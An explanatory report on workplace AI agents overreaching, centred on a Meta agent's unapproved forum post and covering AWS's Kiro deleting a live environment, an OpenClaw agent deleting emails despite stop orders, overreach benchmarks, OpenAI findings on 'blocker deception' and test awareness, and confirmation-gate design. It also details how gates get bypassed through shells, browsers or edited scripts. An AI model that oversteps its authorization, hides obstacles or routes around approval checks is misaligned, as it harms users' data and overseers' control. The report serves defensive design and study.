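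Clayton also said that the outcome would have been avoided if the engineer who acted had "known better". Expertise reduces the risk of being misled by an AI but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

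A more practical remedy is to tell people what to check. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, gave password-storage tasks to 21 students and 80 freelance developers. Many doubted the AI's security answers but pasted its code anyway. Freelancers who were explicitly told to store the passwords securely produced safer code, and the instruction worked just as well when they were also told to use AI.

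At Meta, the test would have had to cover who could open the data after the change. The advice might have passed if the employee had checked only whether it solved the original problem. A prompt to check access would have been more useful than a reminder that a bot wrote the post.

### Review of the change and an alarm

Review by a second person would have guarded against bad advice, whether it came from an agent or a colleague. Nobody has said what kind of change the employee made, so it is unclear whether Meta's procedures required a review. The Decoder's reference to a chain reaction suggests that the employee's step may not have looked like it would give anyone access to sensitive data. A reviewer who saw only that step might have approved it too. Reviewers are more likely to catch such a problem if the software shows them the consequences of a change, such as how many more people could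 open a set of records.

An alarm could have ended the exposure sooner, though it would not have corrected either error. The Information wrote that the agent "triggered a major security alert", which could mean that software detected the problem or only that Meta declared an incident. Either a person or software noticed the problem within two hours. Software that compares who can open sensitive data before and after each change could in principle raise an alarm within minutes, or reverse the change automatically.

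Sensitive data was also too widely accessible inside Meta on another occasion. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that anyone in the company could access data collected from employees' laptops, believed to include keystrokes and screen content. Clayton said Meta had no indication of improper access by employees. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to examine both Meta's agents and its controls on internal data.

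### Who was at fault

Meta says the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the outcome by knowing more or doing other checks. Landymore describes this as shifting the blame to human error, but Meta's argument deserves more credit. People often give wrong answers on company forums, and this rarely causes a disaster because whoever makes a change is expected to check it first. The reply was labeled, and the employee had the access needed to make the change and presumably some chance to test it. If employees could blame whoever advised them, they would have less reason to do the one check that works against every kind of bad advice.

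Judges in several jurisdictions have taken a similar view of lawyers, sanctioning them for filing documents with citations that an AI made up. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treated these cases as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

One argument against Meta's position is that publishing an answer is an action, and the agent took it without approval. The engineer therefore had no chance to read the analysis before others could use it. The Verge acknowledges that a person could have posted the same bad advice, but says a person might have tested it further and used more judgment before sharing it. A colleague who is unsure can also say so or not reply.

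People may also be less easily misled by another person than by an AI. In a further experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83 percent of the time and the human advisor's 65 percent, although 94 percent of those who had talked to the AI recognized that it was an AI. When advisors argued for a wrong answer to the last question, the AI succeeded 63 percent of the time and people 33 percent. Human advisors who had given that wrong answer themselves succeeded 43 percent of the time. The human advisors were strangers discussing puzzles, not engineers answering a colleague, and the groups were small, so this is only weak evidence about Meta, but it counts against assuming that the same mistake from a person would have been equally convincing.

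The Verge's reply also has a weakness, because it relies on the word "might". Engineers often answer from memory, and a busy one could have pasted the agent's text into the thread after only glancing at it.

Legal decisions in disputes between companies and the public suggest that the organization running an AI tool is responsible for what the tool produces. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues also discuss, the airline argued that it was not answerable for what its chatbot had told a customer, because the chatbot was an entity of its own. A tribunal disagreed and found Air Canada liable for the misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a German ruling against Google over false AI-generated answers. Google had argued that users knew not to trust such answers blindly, much as Clayton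 stressed that the employee knew a bot had written the reply. The court rejected Google's argument because nothing had indicated to readers that the content was unreliable. Both cases are loose parallels, since Meta's post did carry a label and neither case concerned a company's own staff.

Meta's argument is a reasonable answer to the charge that the agent caused the exposure, but it doesn't explain the unapproved post. The opposing argument explains what was wrong with the post, but it cannot show that someone reviewing the post for approval would have caught the bad advice. Both arguments are mostly about the agent and the employee who acted on its advice, but Meta was responsible for what its in-house tool could post, and for systems in which one employee's mistake could expose sensitive data for almost two hours. Clayton's reference to "other checks" implies that the change could go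 through without them.

On the public evidence, most of the fault therefore lies with Meta's arrangements. How much lies with the employee who acted on the reply depends on how obvious the error was and whether any procedure required a test or a review. Meta has not published either detail.

### Whether the agent was "rogue"

The Information used the word "rogue" in its headline and first sentence, and many other outlets repeated it. In a weak sense, an agent is rogue if it does something its user has not approved. The forum post fits that description, though a default setting may have been responsible for it. In a stronger sense, a rogue agent works against the people in charge of it, for instance by evading their controls or refusing to stop. No public account of the March incident describes anything like that, such as the agent concealing the post or resisting correction. The agent answered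 the question it had been asked to analyze, under a label that identified it as a bot.

The Verge wrote that the OpenClaw agent in Summer Yue's inbox, which kept deleting emails after Yue told it to stop, had gone "more directly rogue". By August 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) was reporting on models that had "gone rogue" by breaking into outside organizations' systems during security tests, so the word now covers both those break-ins and a forum reply.

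*Overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, is a more accurate term for the post, but it does not apply to the bad advice. Language models give wrong answers even when they do exactly what their users ask, and this answer could have misled the engineer just as easily in a private chat.

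## How often workplace agents go beyond what they were asked

Nobody has published a figure for how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do in ordinary work. Incidents at other companies and tests by researchers suggest that the post at Meta was not unusual for an agent, and that it made the news because of its consequences.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports both the newspaper's account and Amazon's reply.

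The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon calls it an extremely limited event that prompted no customer inquiries, and attributes it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action.

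This explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. A person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer repairing a live system would presumably have tried something less drastic first. As at Meta, the wording of the request isn't public. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests a broad request and no check on how the agent carried it out.

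According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes by people as well as by agents, although The Decoder considers it hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of user error.

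The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but then told GeekWire that the event had happened outside AWS, in another part of the company.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, called engineers to a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a longer run of incidents. According to the newspaper, Treadwell also wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. *Are AI agents actually slowing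 us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report at length.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such approval. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared from the note by the time of the meeting.

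Amazon does seem to have tightened its reviews. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. According to NDTV, Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. If that requirement covered every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI. Public evidence supports the claim that an executive put the sign-off rule in writing, but not that Amazon ever enforced it.

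Amazon's account of one of the March outages closely resembles the second half of the events at Meta. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Nothing suggests that the tool did more than answer a question, so this was bad advice rather than overreach.

### Disruptive agents inside Meta

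In August 2026 Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, an investigation of Meta's plan to reorganize itself around AI agents. The article drew on internal documents and reported that, by Meta's own data, agents were falling short of the productivity gains executives had hoped for.

Reuters also found internal posts about reliability, which TechSpot summarizes. Infrastructure teams had raised concerns about the growing amount of AI-generated code as early as March, the month of the forum incident. A post from April warned that poorly supervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions" that a person probably wouldn't take. If Meta's agents and Amazon's are alike, that contradicts Amazon's view that manual work could as easily have caused its outage. But the warning doesn't show that the agents went beyond what they were asked, because an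 agent can also take such actions when an engineer has asked for them.

According to the same internal posts, major technical and security incidents at Meta had risen 40 percent from the previous year, and the time employees spent responding to them had risen 70 percent. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on these figures.

A larger volume of work could account for much of the rise in incidents. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 percent, while incidents rose 40 percent. If both figures cover the same period and systems, incidents per code change fell by more than half. That comparison may make the agents look better than they are, since they could be splitting work into more and smaller changes. New or upgraded features that reached users rose only 36 percent, so incidents per feature stayed about the same.

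Meta also had fewer people to prevent and repair failures. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs on 20 May and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week. *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026) reports that infrastructure and product teams lost a further 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to AI training data work, and that some of those engineers took critical knowledge of their systems with them. The layoffs can't explain the warnings from March and April, but they could have contributed to the yearly rise in incidents, depending on when Meta measured it.

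Some of the incidents may have involved AI but no overreach. In June, hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot. According to Klaric, anyone could obtain an account by asking the bot to replace the owner's email address with another. The bot did what its user asked, and the fault was that Meta had let it do this for people who didn't own the accounts.

Osmonbekov covered the August 2026 disclosure that a Meta model had broken into another organization's systems. That break-in is a separate matter because it happened during a misconfigured security test, not while an employee was using an agent for work.

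### Benchmarks of unrequested actions

Researchers can study overreach by giving agents harmless tasks and recording what the agents do, without waiting for companies to disclose it. Researchers must first decide what counts as going too far, which is difficult because users rarely list everything an agent must not do.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an action overeager if it reasonably pursues the user's goal but the user never authorized it. The prompts contain no tricks, and an agent can always finish the task within its scope. In one example, researchers asked four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) to do the same cleanup, and three of them deleted a file called ".env.old". Such files usually hold a program's old settings, often including passwords, so deleting one could be useful cleanup or destroy the only copy of something the user needs. Kiro's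 deletion of the AWS environment may have been the same behavior on a larger scale.

The paper also requires the test software to log every route by which an agent could take one of the forbidden actions. If the log misses a forbidden action, the agent's score will be better than it should be. A company that tried to count how often its own agents overreach would have the same problem.

*OverAct* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which an agent may use only the tools that the user's literal words entail. A banking agent asked to "check my balance" would fail if it also opened the customer's recent payments. The paper acknowledges that this standard can differ from what a particular user would want, and it does not treat every excess as harmful or unwelcome. By this standard, the forum post at Meta was overreach if the engineer typed something like "analyze this question", even if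 they would have been happy for the agent to publish the answer.

A third approach is to write down in advance what the agent may do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives each of 286 tasks its own authorization contract, which the researchers modeled on real incidents. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, or 6,864 runs in total. The agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2 percent of delegated tasks.

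More reasoning did not consistently reduce overstepping. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted by an attacker, so defenses against attacks would miss much of the problem. Agents overstepped about as often when no direct harm followed as when it did. An unauthorized action that harms nobody is unlikely to become an incident, so if workplace agents behave similarly, the cases that reach the press are a small and unusually damaging share of the total.

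*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, with 648 samples across seven domains. The researchers evaluated 13 models in 25,207 runs, about three per model on each sample. Every sample includes a tempting shortcut that the user has not authorized, but the agent never needs it because there is also a permitted way to finish that takes some effort.

The benchmark covers four kinds of limit:

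- data the agent may not access;
- tools it may not use;
- objectives beyond the one the user requested;
- work that continues past the period the user allowed.

Fixed rules detect whether an agent has crossed one of these limits, while a language model judges whether the agent completed the task. Rules are less flexible than a model, but they produce the same result each time, and an agent's plausible explanation of what it did can't change that result.

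The Meta agent's post would probably fall under objectives, because the engineer had requested an analysis and the agent also answered the colleague. But publishing the analysis was no easier than returning it to the engineer, so a benchmark built around tempting shortcuts may not capture whatever happened at Meta.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

AI developers also test models for overreach before release and report the results in *system cards*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that in agentic coding tasks, the model went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by doing things nobody had requested, but that absolute rates remained low.

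OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives a much more alarming figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same family. In a test that drew on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

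The low rates in the system card and the 48 percent result are compatible because the tests put the model in very different situations. If a task is impossible within the rules, a model can succeed only by breaking them. Most coding tasks can be completed within the rules, so there is less reason to break them. Quoting either result as the overall rate at which GPT-5.6 overreaches would be misleading.

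OpenAI built the test with a known failure in mind and may have trained the new model to avoid that type of failure, so the 0 percent result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has anticipated. The number of runs also matters, because a model that never overreached in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 3 percent.

The tests that most resemble office work put models in simulated professional settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "realistic work environments", alongside tests of whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer. In browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI looks for misconduct such as unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access. It found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to do such things, a more modest claim than a fall from 48 percent to zero. An unapproved forum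 reply doesn't fit any of those three examples, so a model could do well on them and still post without approval.

In November 2026 OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Such omissions are not overreach, but they would make it harder for people who rely on an agent's own reports to notice when something had gone wrong.

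OpenAI's results suggest that overreach became more common with GPT-5.6 and less common with the models that followed. The agent at Meta ran on an unnamed model from March 2026 or earlier, so results for models released in the autumn are weak evidence of how likely it was to post without approval. But they show that a newer model can overreach more than an older one, and that a company can change its risk of overreach by switching models without changing any permissions.

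### Why there is no rate for agents at work

Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times agents overreached and how many tasks they did. Neither number is public for any large company.

The known cases are a poor guide to how often agents overreach because companies choose what to disclose. The Meta incident, the Kiro outage and the April warning about disruptive agents all became public through leaked documents or unnamed employees, and the companies commented only after reporters had the story. An agent's deletion of emails from Summer Yue's inbox became known because Yue chose to write about it. Many smaller cases must have gone unreported, especially when the user noticed in time or didn't mind.

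The number of tasks matters just as much. Ten serious incidents in a year would be alarming if a company's agents had carried out 10,000 tasks, but reassuring if they had carried out 100 million. Companies have been pushing staff to use agents more. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that the company considers engineers' use of AI in performance reviews. Incidents would rise under such a policy even if the risk per task stayed the same.

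Researchers know exactly how many tasks they set in a benchmark, but those tasks are not a random sample of work. Suppose that one workplace task in 50 put an agent under the kind of pressure found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, and that agents never overreached otherwise. The overreach rate would then be about 0.4 percent of all tasks, rather than 19.2 percent. A company whose agents handled 10,000 tasks a day would still have about 38 cases daily. Nobody knows whether one in 50 is close to the true share, and the estimated rate rises or falls in proportion to it.

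The rate also depends on whether it is measured per task or per tool call. A single task can involve dozens of calls, and an agent can overreach in any of them. If every task took 20 calls and each call carried the same independent risk, a rate of 19.2 percent per task would correspond to only about 1.1 percent per call. A company could then truthfully say that the same agent stayed within its limits in 81 percent of tasks or in 99 percent of calls.

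Test results could also be too favorable, because a model that recognizes a test may be more careful than it would be in ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Researchers also choose the permissions used in tests, whereas Kiro had access that Amazon had not expected the engineer to have.

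A company could get a much better estimate from its own records by drawing a random sample of agent sessions and having people compare each action with the user's request. OpenAI took a step in this direction in its GPT-6 Astra system card, where it tried to forecast misbehavior by simulating internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Such traffic should resemble real work more closely than invented tasks do. But a rate from coding sessions at an AI company wouldn't necessarily apply to an agent that reads and answers messages on a company forum.

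## How a confirmation gate works, and why an instruction to ask first is not one

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent run by Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it only to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and had told it to do nothing until she said so. A model may lose or misread an instruction like this, because it is only text. A confirmation gate would have blocked the deletions until she approved them, even if the model had lost or misread her instruction.

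### Summer Yue's inbox

The agent ran on Yue's Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old email from some accounts when Yue asked it to check a personal inbox too. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident and describes a screenshot of the conversation. The agent ran one command after another to find and trash old mail. One command, labeled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but the commands continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

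Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete them. Both rely on the account Yue posted on X, which had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". She wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the harness shortens an agent's history to make room. During compaction, the agent lost her original instruction.

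This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. They may not have reached the model while it was working, or the model may have read them and continued, and no published log shows which happened.

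Afterwards the agent told Yue it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before executing it, but that rule was also only text.

### How compaction loses an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. An agent's history contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of every tool call, so reading a large inbox can fill the window. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the harness then replaces the history with a shorter version and sends the model only that version from then on. The model no longer receives anything the shorter version omits.

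Automatic compaction was on by default shortly before the incident, according to OpenClaw's documentation (OpenClaw, 2026). A November copy of OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes the current process, in which a model summarizes older messages and the harness keeps recent ones word for word. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it. By default, OpenClaw doesn't notify the user of compaction.

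Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox case in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but wait for approval before acting. Once the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness compacted it into a summary, and the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

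The instruction survived compaction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in about 37 percent of the sessions where the instruction was lost and in 8 percent of those where it survived. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the problem, but the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

Better models also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The prompt for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a dropped rule is unlikely to return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while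 GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 percent of them. It lost 6 percent of requests for features, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature request from the files it has been working on, but an instruction such as "ask me first" may exist only in the conversation. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without that instruction.

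However, agents can also break rules that are still in their context. In the programming tasks, agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction, when they still had the rules.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence that losing a rule can cause violations. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule while they could see it in full, but broke it in 30 percent of cases after compaction. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary.

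The effect of compaction depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing text that many harnesses keep intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. The hard rule that Yue's agent saved may therefore have been no safer than her original request, depending on how the harness reloaded it.

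Most of the increase involved rules an organization had chosen for itself, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Compaction had much less effect on actions models are trained to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A company's rule against posting without approval is in the first group, because posting a reply is normally harmless and helpful.

Developers can make compaction safer. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect standing rules from the user's messages and add them to every summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of the rules, and in multiple-choice tests the agent's model then followed them 93 to 96 percent of the time. OpenClaw now carries a shortened copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions. This would probably have preserved Yue's instruction, because it was part of the request. According to OpenClaw's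 documentation, older details and pending requests may still be lost.

### The difference between an instruction and a gate

An instruction influences which tool calls the model makes, while a gate determines whether the harness carries them out. If a model stops following an instruction to ask before posting, it may call the posting tool anyway. A harness with no gate will then publish the post, while a harness with a gate will request approval first.

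Baracaldo (*From Alignment to Access Control*, 2026) calls reliance on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, because it amounts to asking the model to comply. Baracaldo's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. In Baracaldo's view, separate software should have enforced access rules at a point the agent could not bypass.

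Baracaldo accepts softer methods for vague aims, such as preventing a chatbot from flattering its users, because nobody can write an exact test for flattery. A rule about posting is much more precise. The harness can recognize a call that would publish text in a forum, so the operator doesn't have to depend on the model's judgment. An instruction is still useful alongside the gate because it can lead the agent to offer a draft before it tries to post, and it may cover situations the operator did not foresee.

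Moving such limits out of the model's instructions is part of a broader change in how people build agents. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the software around a model, including its memory, tools and limits on execution, rather than the model itself.

OpenClaw's documentation dated 20 January 2026 describes a gate for commands, so the gate was already available when the agent deleted Yue's emails. The screenshot shows the agent deleting mail by running commands, so this gate could have covered the deletions. If Yue had set it to ask every time, the harness would have stopped at the first command, even with her instruction gone from the model's context. No report describes her settings. Since the commands ran one after another, probably either the prompts were off or the settings already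 allowed the mail program.

### The gate step by step

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes approval gates in a working business system that manages work orders. Twenty of its 85 tools require approval. A similar gate for a tool that posts forum replies would work as follows.

1. The harness intercepts the tool call before anything appears in the forum.
2. The harness matches the call to a rule that allows it, denies it or requires approval. Deciding which actions need approval is a separate policy choice, but once someone has written the rule, ordinary code applies it.
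3. The harness saves the exact parameters: the full text of the reply, the thread, and the account that would post it.
4. It shows a person the reply and its destination. "Allow post_reply?" would be a poor prompt, because it does not show what the agent wants to publish or who would see it.
5. It waits for an answer. The model cannot supply the answer itself.
6. If the person approves, the harness posts the saved reply. If not, it returns a refusal to the model, preferably with the person's reason.
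7. It logs the decision, who made it, when, and the exact text involved.

In pseudocode, a simple version might look like this:

```
function post_reply(thread, text):
    action = save_copy(thread, text, account)
    rule   = find_rule("post_reply", action)

    if rule is DENY:
        log(action, "denied by rule")
        return "Not posted: posting here is not allowed."

    if rule is ASK:
        answer = ask_person(
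            who     = invoking_user,
            show    = [action.text, action.thread, audience(action.thread)],
            timeout = 30 minutes)
        log(action, answer)
        if answer is not APPROVED:
            return "Not posted: " + answer.reason

    result = forum.publish(action)
    log(action, result)
    return result
```

The model can call `post_reply` but must not be able to call `forum.publish`, so the harness must not give it the forum login. `post_reply` never uses the conversation to determine whether approval is needed, so compaction can't remove the rule. If nobody replies within 30 minutes, the answer is not `APPROVED` and the harness doesn't post.

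Pan and Hou's system shows that a company can build approvals into an agent's tools. An agent succeeded at 88 percent of 50 test tasks with their tools and 64 percent with conventional ones. But the two sets of tools also differed in how they searched for records, previewed changes and handled errors, so approvals may have contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

### Choices in the design

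When nobody answers, the harness has to refuse the action, allow it, or send the request to someone else. Refusal makes sense for a forum reply, because the colleague only has to wait longer. It can do more harm when the agent is trying to repair a failing system at night, so the operator can name a second approver for such cases. If the harness allows the action after a timeout, the gate only delays it, and a person who is asleep or in a meeting cannot stop it.

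The agent can stop while it waits for a decision or continue with other work. Pan and Hou's system gives the agent an ID for the pending request, lets it do something else, and notifies it when a decision arrives. This prevents one unanswered request from holding up a whole session, but the agent might treat the action as finished, for instance by telling the colleague that an answer is in the thread. The harness should therefore mark the result clearly as pending and refuse any later step that depends on it. It should also store the request outside the model's context, because compaction could otherwise remove it during a long wait.

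If a person denies a command after the agent has moved on, OpenClaw sends a message to the agent's session saying that the command did not run. Without that message, the agent could keep waiting or proceed as if the command had succeeded.

The right approver depends on the action. The engineer who invoked the agent is the obvious approver for a forum reply, since they know whether they wanted to publish an answer. If the action changes who can open a set of records, the owner of the data may be a better judge. Pan and Hou's system sends each request to an approver named in the tool's policy. The harness also has to check the approver's identity. GitLab's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) describes a flaw that let people outside OpenClaw's list of approvers approve commands by typing in a Discord chat.

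An approval can cover one action, a session, or every similar action in future. Broader approvals save time and reduce approval fatigue, but the person cannot inspect actions that the agent has not yet proposed. This matters especially for posts, because two replies from the same posting tool can contain entirely different advice, while a repeated search command does much the same thing each time. An approval for a reply should cover only that text in that thread.

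The approval should also expire. Another employee might answer the question while the request is waiting, or a moderator might move the thread to a forum with a larger audience. Before posting, the harness can check that the destination is still the one the person saw, and ask again if it has changed.

### How gates fail

A gate on one tool does not prevent an action if the agent can do the same thing another way. Suppose a harness requires approval for its posting tool but also gives the agent a command shell, or a browser logged in to the forum. The agent could post through either one, perhaps after the gate has blocked its first attempt. Yue's agent reached her inbox through commands, so a gate on a dedicated email tool would not have stopped the deletions. An agent may even create another route for itself, as the Bau Lab's agents did by installing a mail program when they had no email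 tool.

Automatic posting can also bypass the gate, because the model never calls the posting tool that the gate protects. The fix is to put the gate at a step that all routes share, which for a forum is usually the login that permits writing. If only the gated function can use that login, and the agent's shell and browser have read-only access, every post has to pass the same check.

Rules can also allow more than their author intended. Adding a program that only searches text to OpenClaw's list of allowed commands is fairly safe, but adding Python allows the agent to run almost any code. OpenClaw lets the operator restrict an entry to particular arguments, such as one named script. But if a broader Python entry is still on the list, other scripts can run until the operator removes it.

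OpenClaw's strict setting for inline code requires approval when the agent puts code directly into a command, even if the program that would run it is on the allowed list. A rule for a forum tool would be similarly loose if it allowed all posting when the operator meant to allow only replies in one test thread. A safer rule would specify the account, the destination and the type of post, and require approval for anything else.

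An operator can also switch the prompts off. In OpenClaw, this requires changing both the general configuration and the settings on the machine that runs the commands, because the stricter of the two applies. That protects against a careless change in one place, although OpenClaw also supplies a single local command that changes both. When OpenClaw runs Anthropic's Claude command-line program with prompts off, it also bypasses that program's own permission checks.

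A company can reduce this risk by storing the settings where neither the agent nor an ordinary user can edit them. It should also check the combined policy that the harness applies, since any single settings file may be misleading. It should alert an administrator when someone disables approvals. A temporary exception can end automatically with the session, so nobody has to remember to restore the gate.

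Even with the prompts on, an action can change after a person approves it. If the gate records only that someone approved "a reply", the model could revise the text during the wait and publish words nobody has read. OpenClaw guards against this for commands it sends to another machine by storing the command, folder and session with the approval and rejecting the run if any of them later differs.

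A command can stay the same while a file it uses changes. For example, an agent might edit a script after someone has approved the command that runs it. OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to the file as well. It refuses to create the approval if it can't identify exactly one file to check, and refuses to run the command if that file has changed. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort, because a program can load other files in ways the harness can't fully predict.

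Forum posts have a similar weakness when they contain links. An engineer could approve a reply that links to a document with instructions, and the agent could edit the document before the colleague opened it. The colleague would then read advice the engineer had never seen, even though the text of the reply hadn't changed. The gate can prevent this by attaching a fixed copy of the document to the post, or by refusing links to files that the agent can still edit.

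## Choosing which actions an agent may take alone

A confirmation gate enforces the operator's rule, so the operator first has to decide which actions need a person's approval. If the rule covers too few actions, an agent can publish a reply that nobody wanted. If it covers too many, employees spend their time approving file searches and may stop reading the requests.

### Allow, ask and deny

Most permission systems sort tool calls into three groups: *allow*, *ask* and *deny*. For an agent that helps employees with a company forum, an operator might allow searching and reading, require approval for posting, and deny any change to who can see a thread.

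Rules can overlap, so the order in which the harness checks them matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends any remaining actions to a person. Suppose an operator allows every tool in a forum connector but denies the one that deletes threads. An attempt to delete a thread matches both rules, and the harness refuses it because the deny rule comes first.

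Systems differ more in how they treat an action that no rule mentions. Huang and Zhou's gate refers it to a person, which is cautious but produces more prompts whenever somebody adds a tool. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines five tiers of autonomy. In the highest, the agent acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. One example is a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to review each decision.

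A single autonomy setting for a whole agent works poorly in an office, because the same agent can take both trivial and consequential actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends a separate permission, checkpoint and recovery route for each class of action, such as reading, reversible edits and external communication. It also distinguishes access from authority. Being able to open a shared calendar does not give an agent the right to cancel someone else's meeting. By the same reasoning, being able to read a colleague's question does not give it the right to answer.

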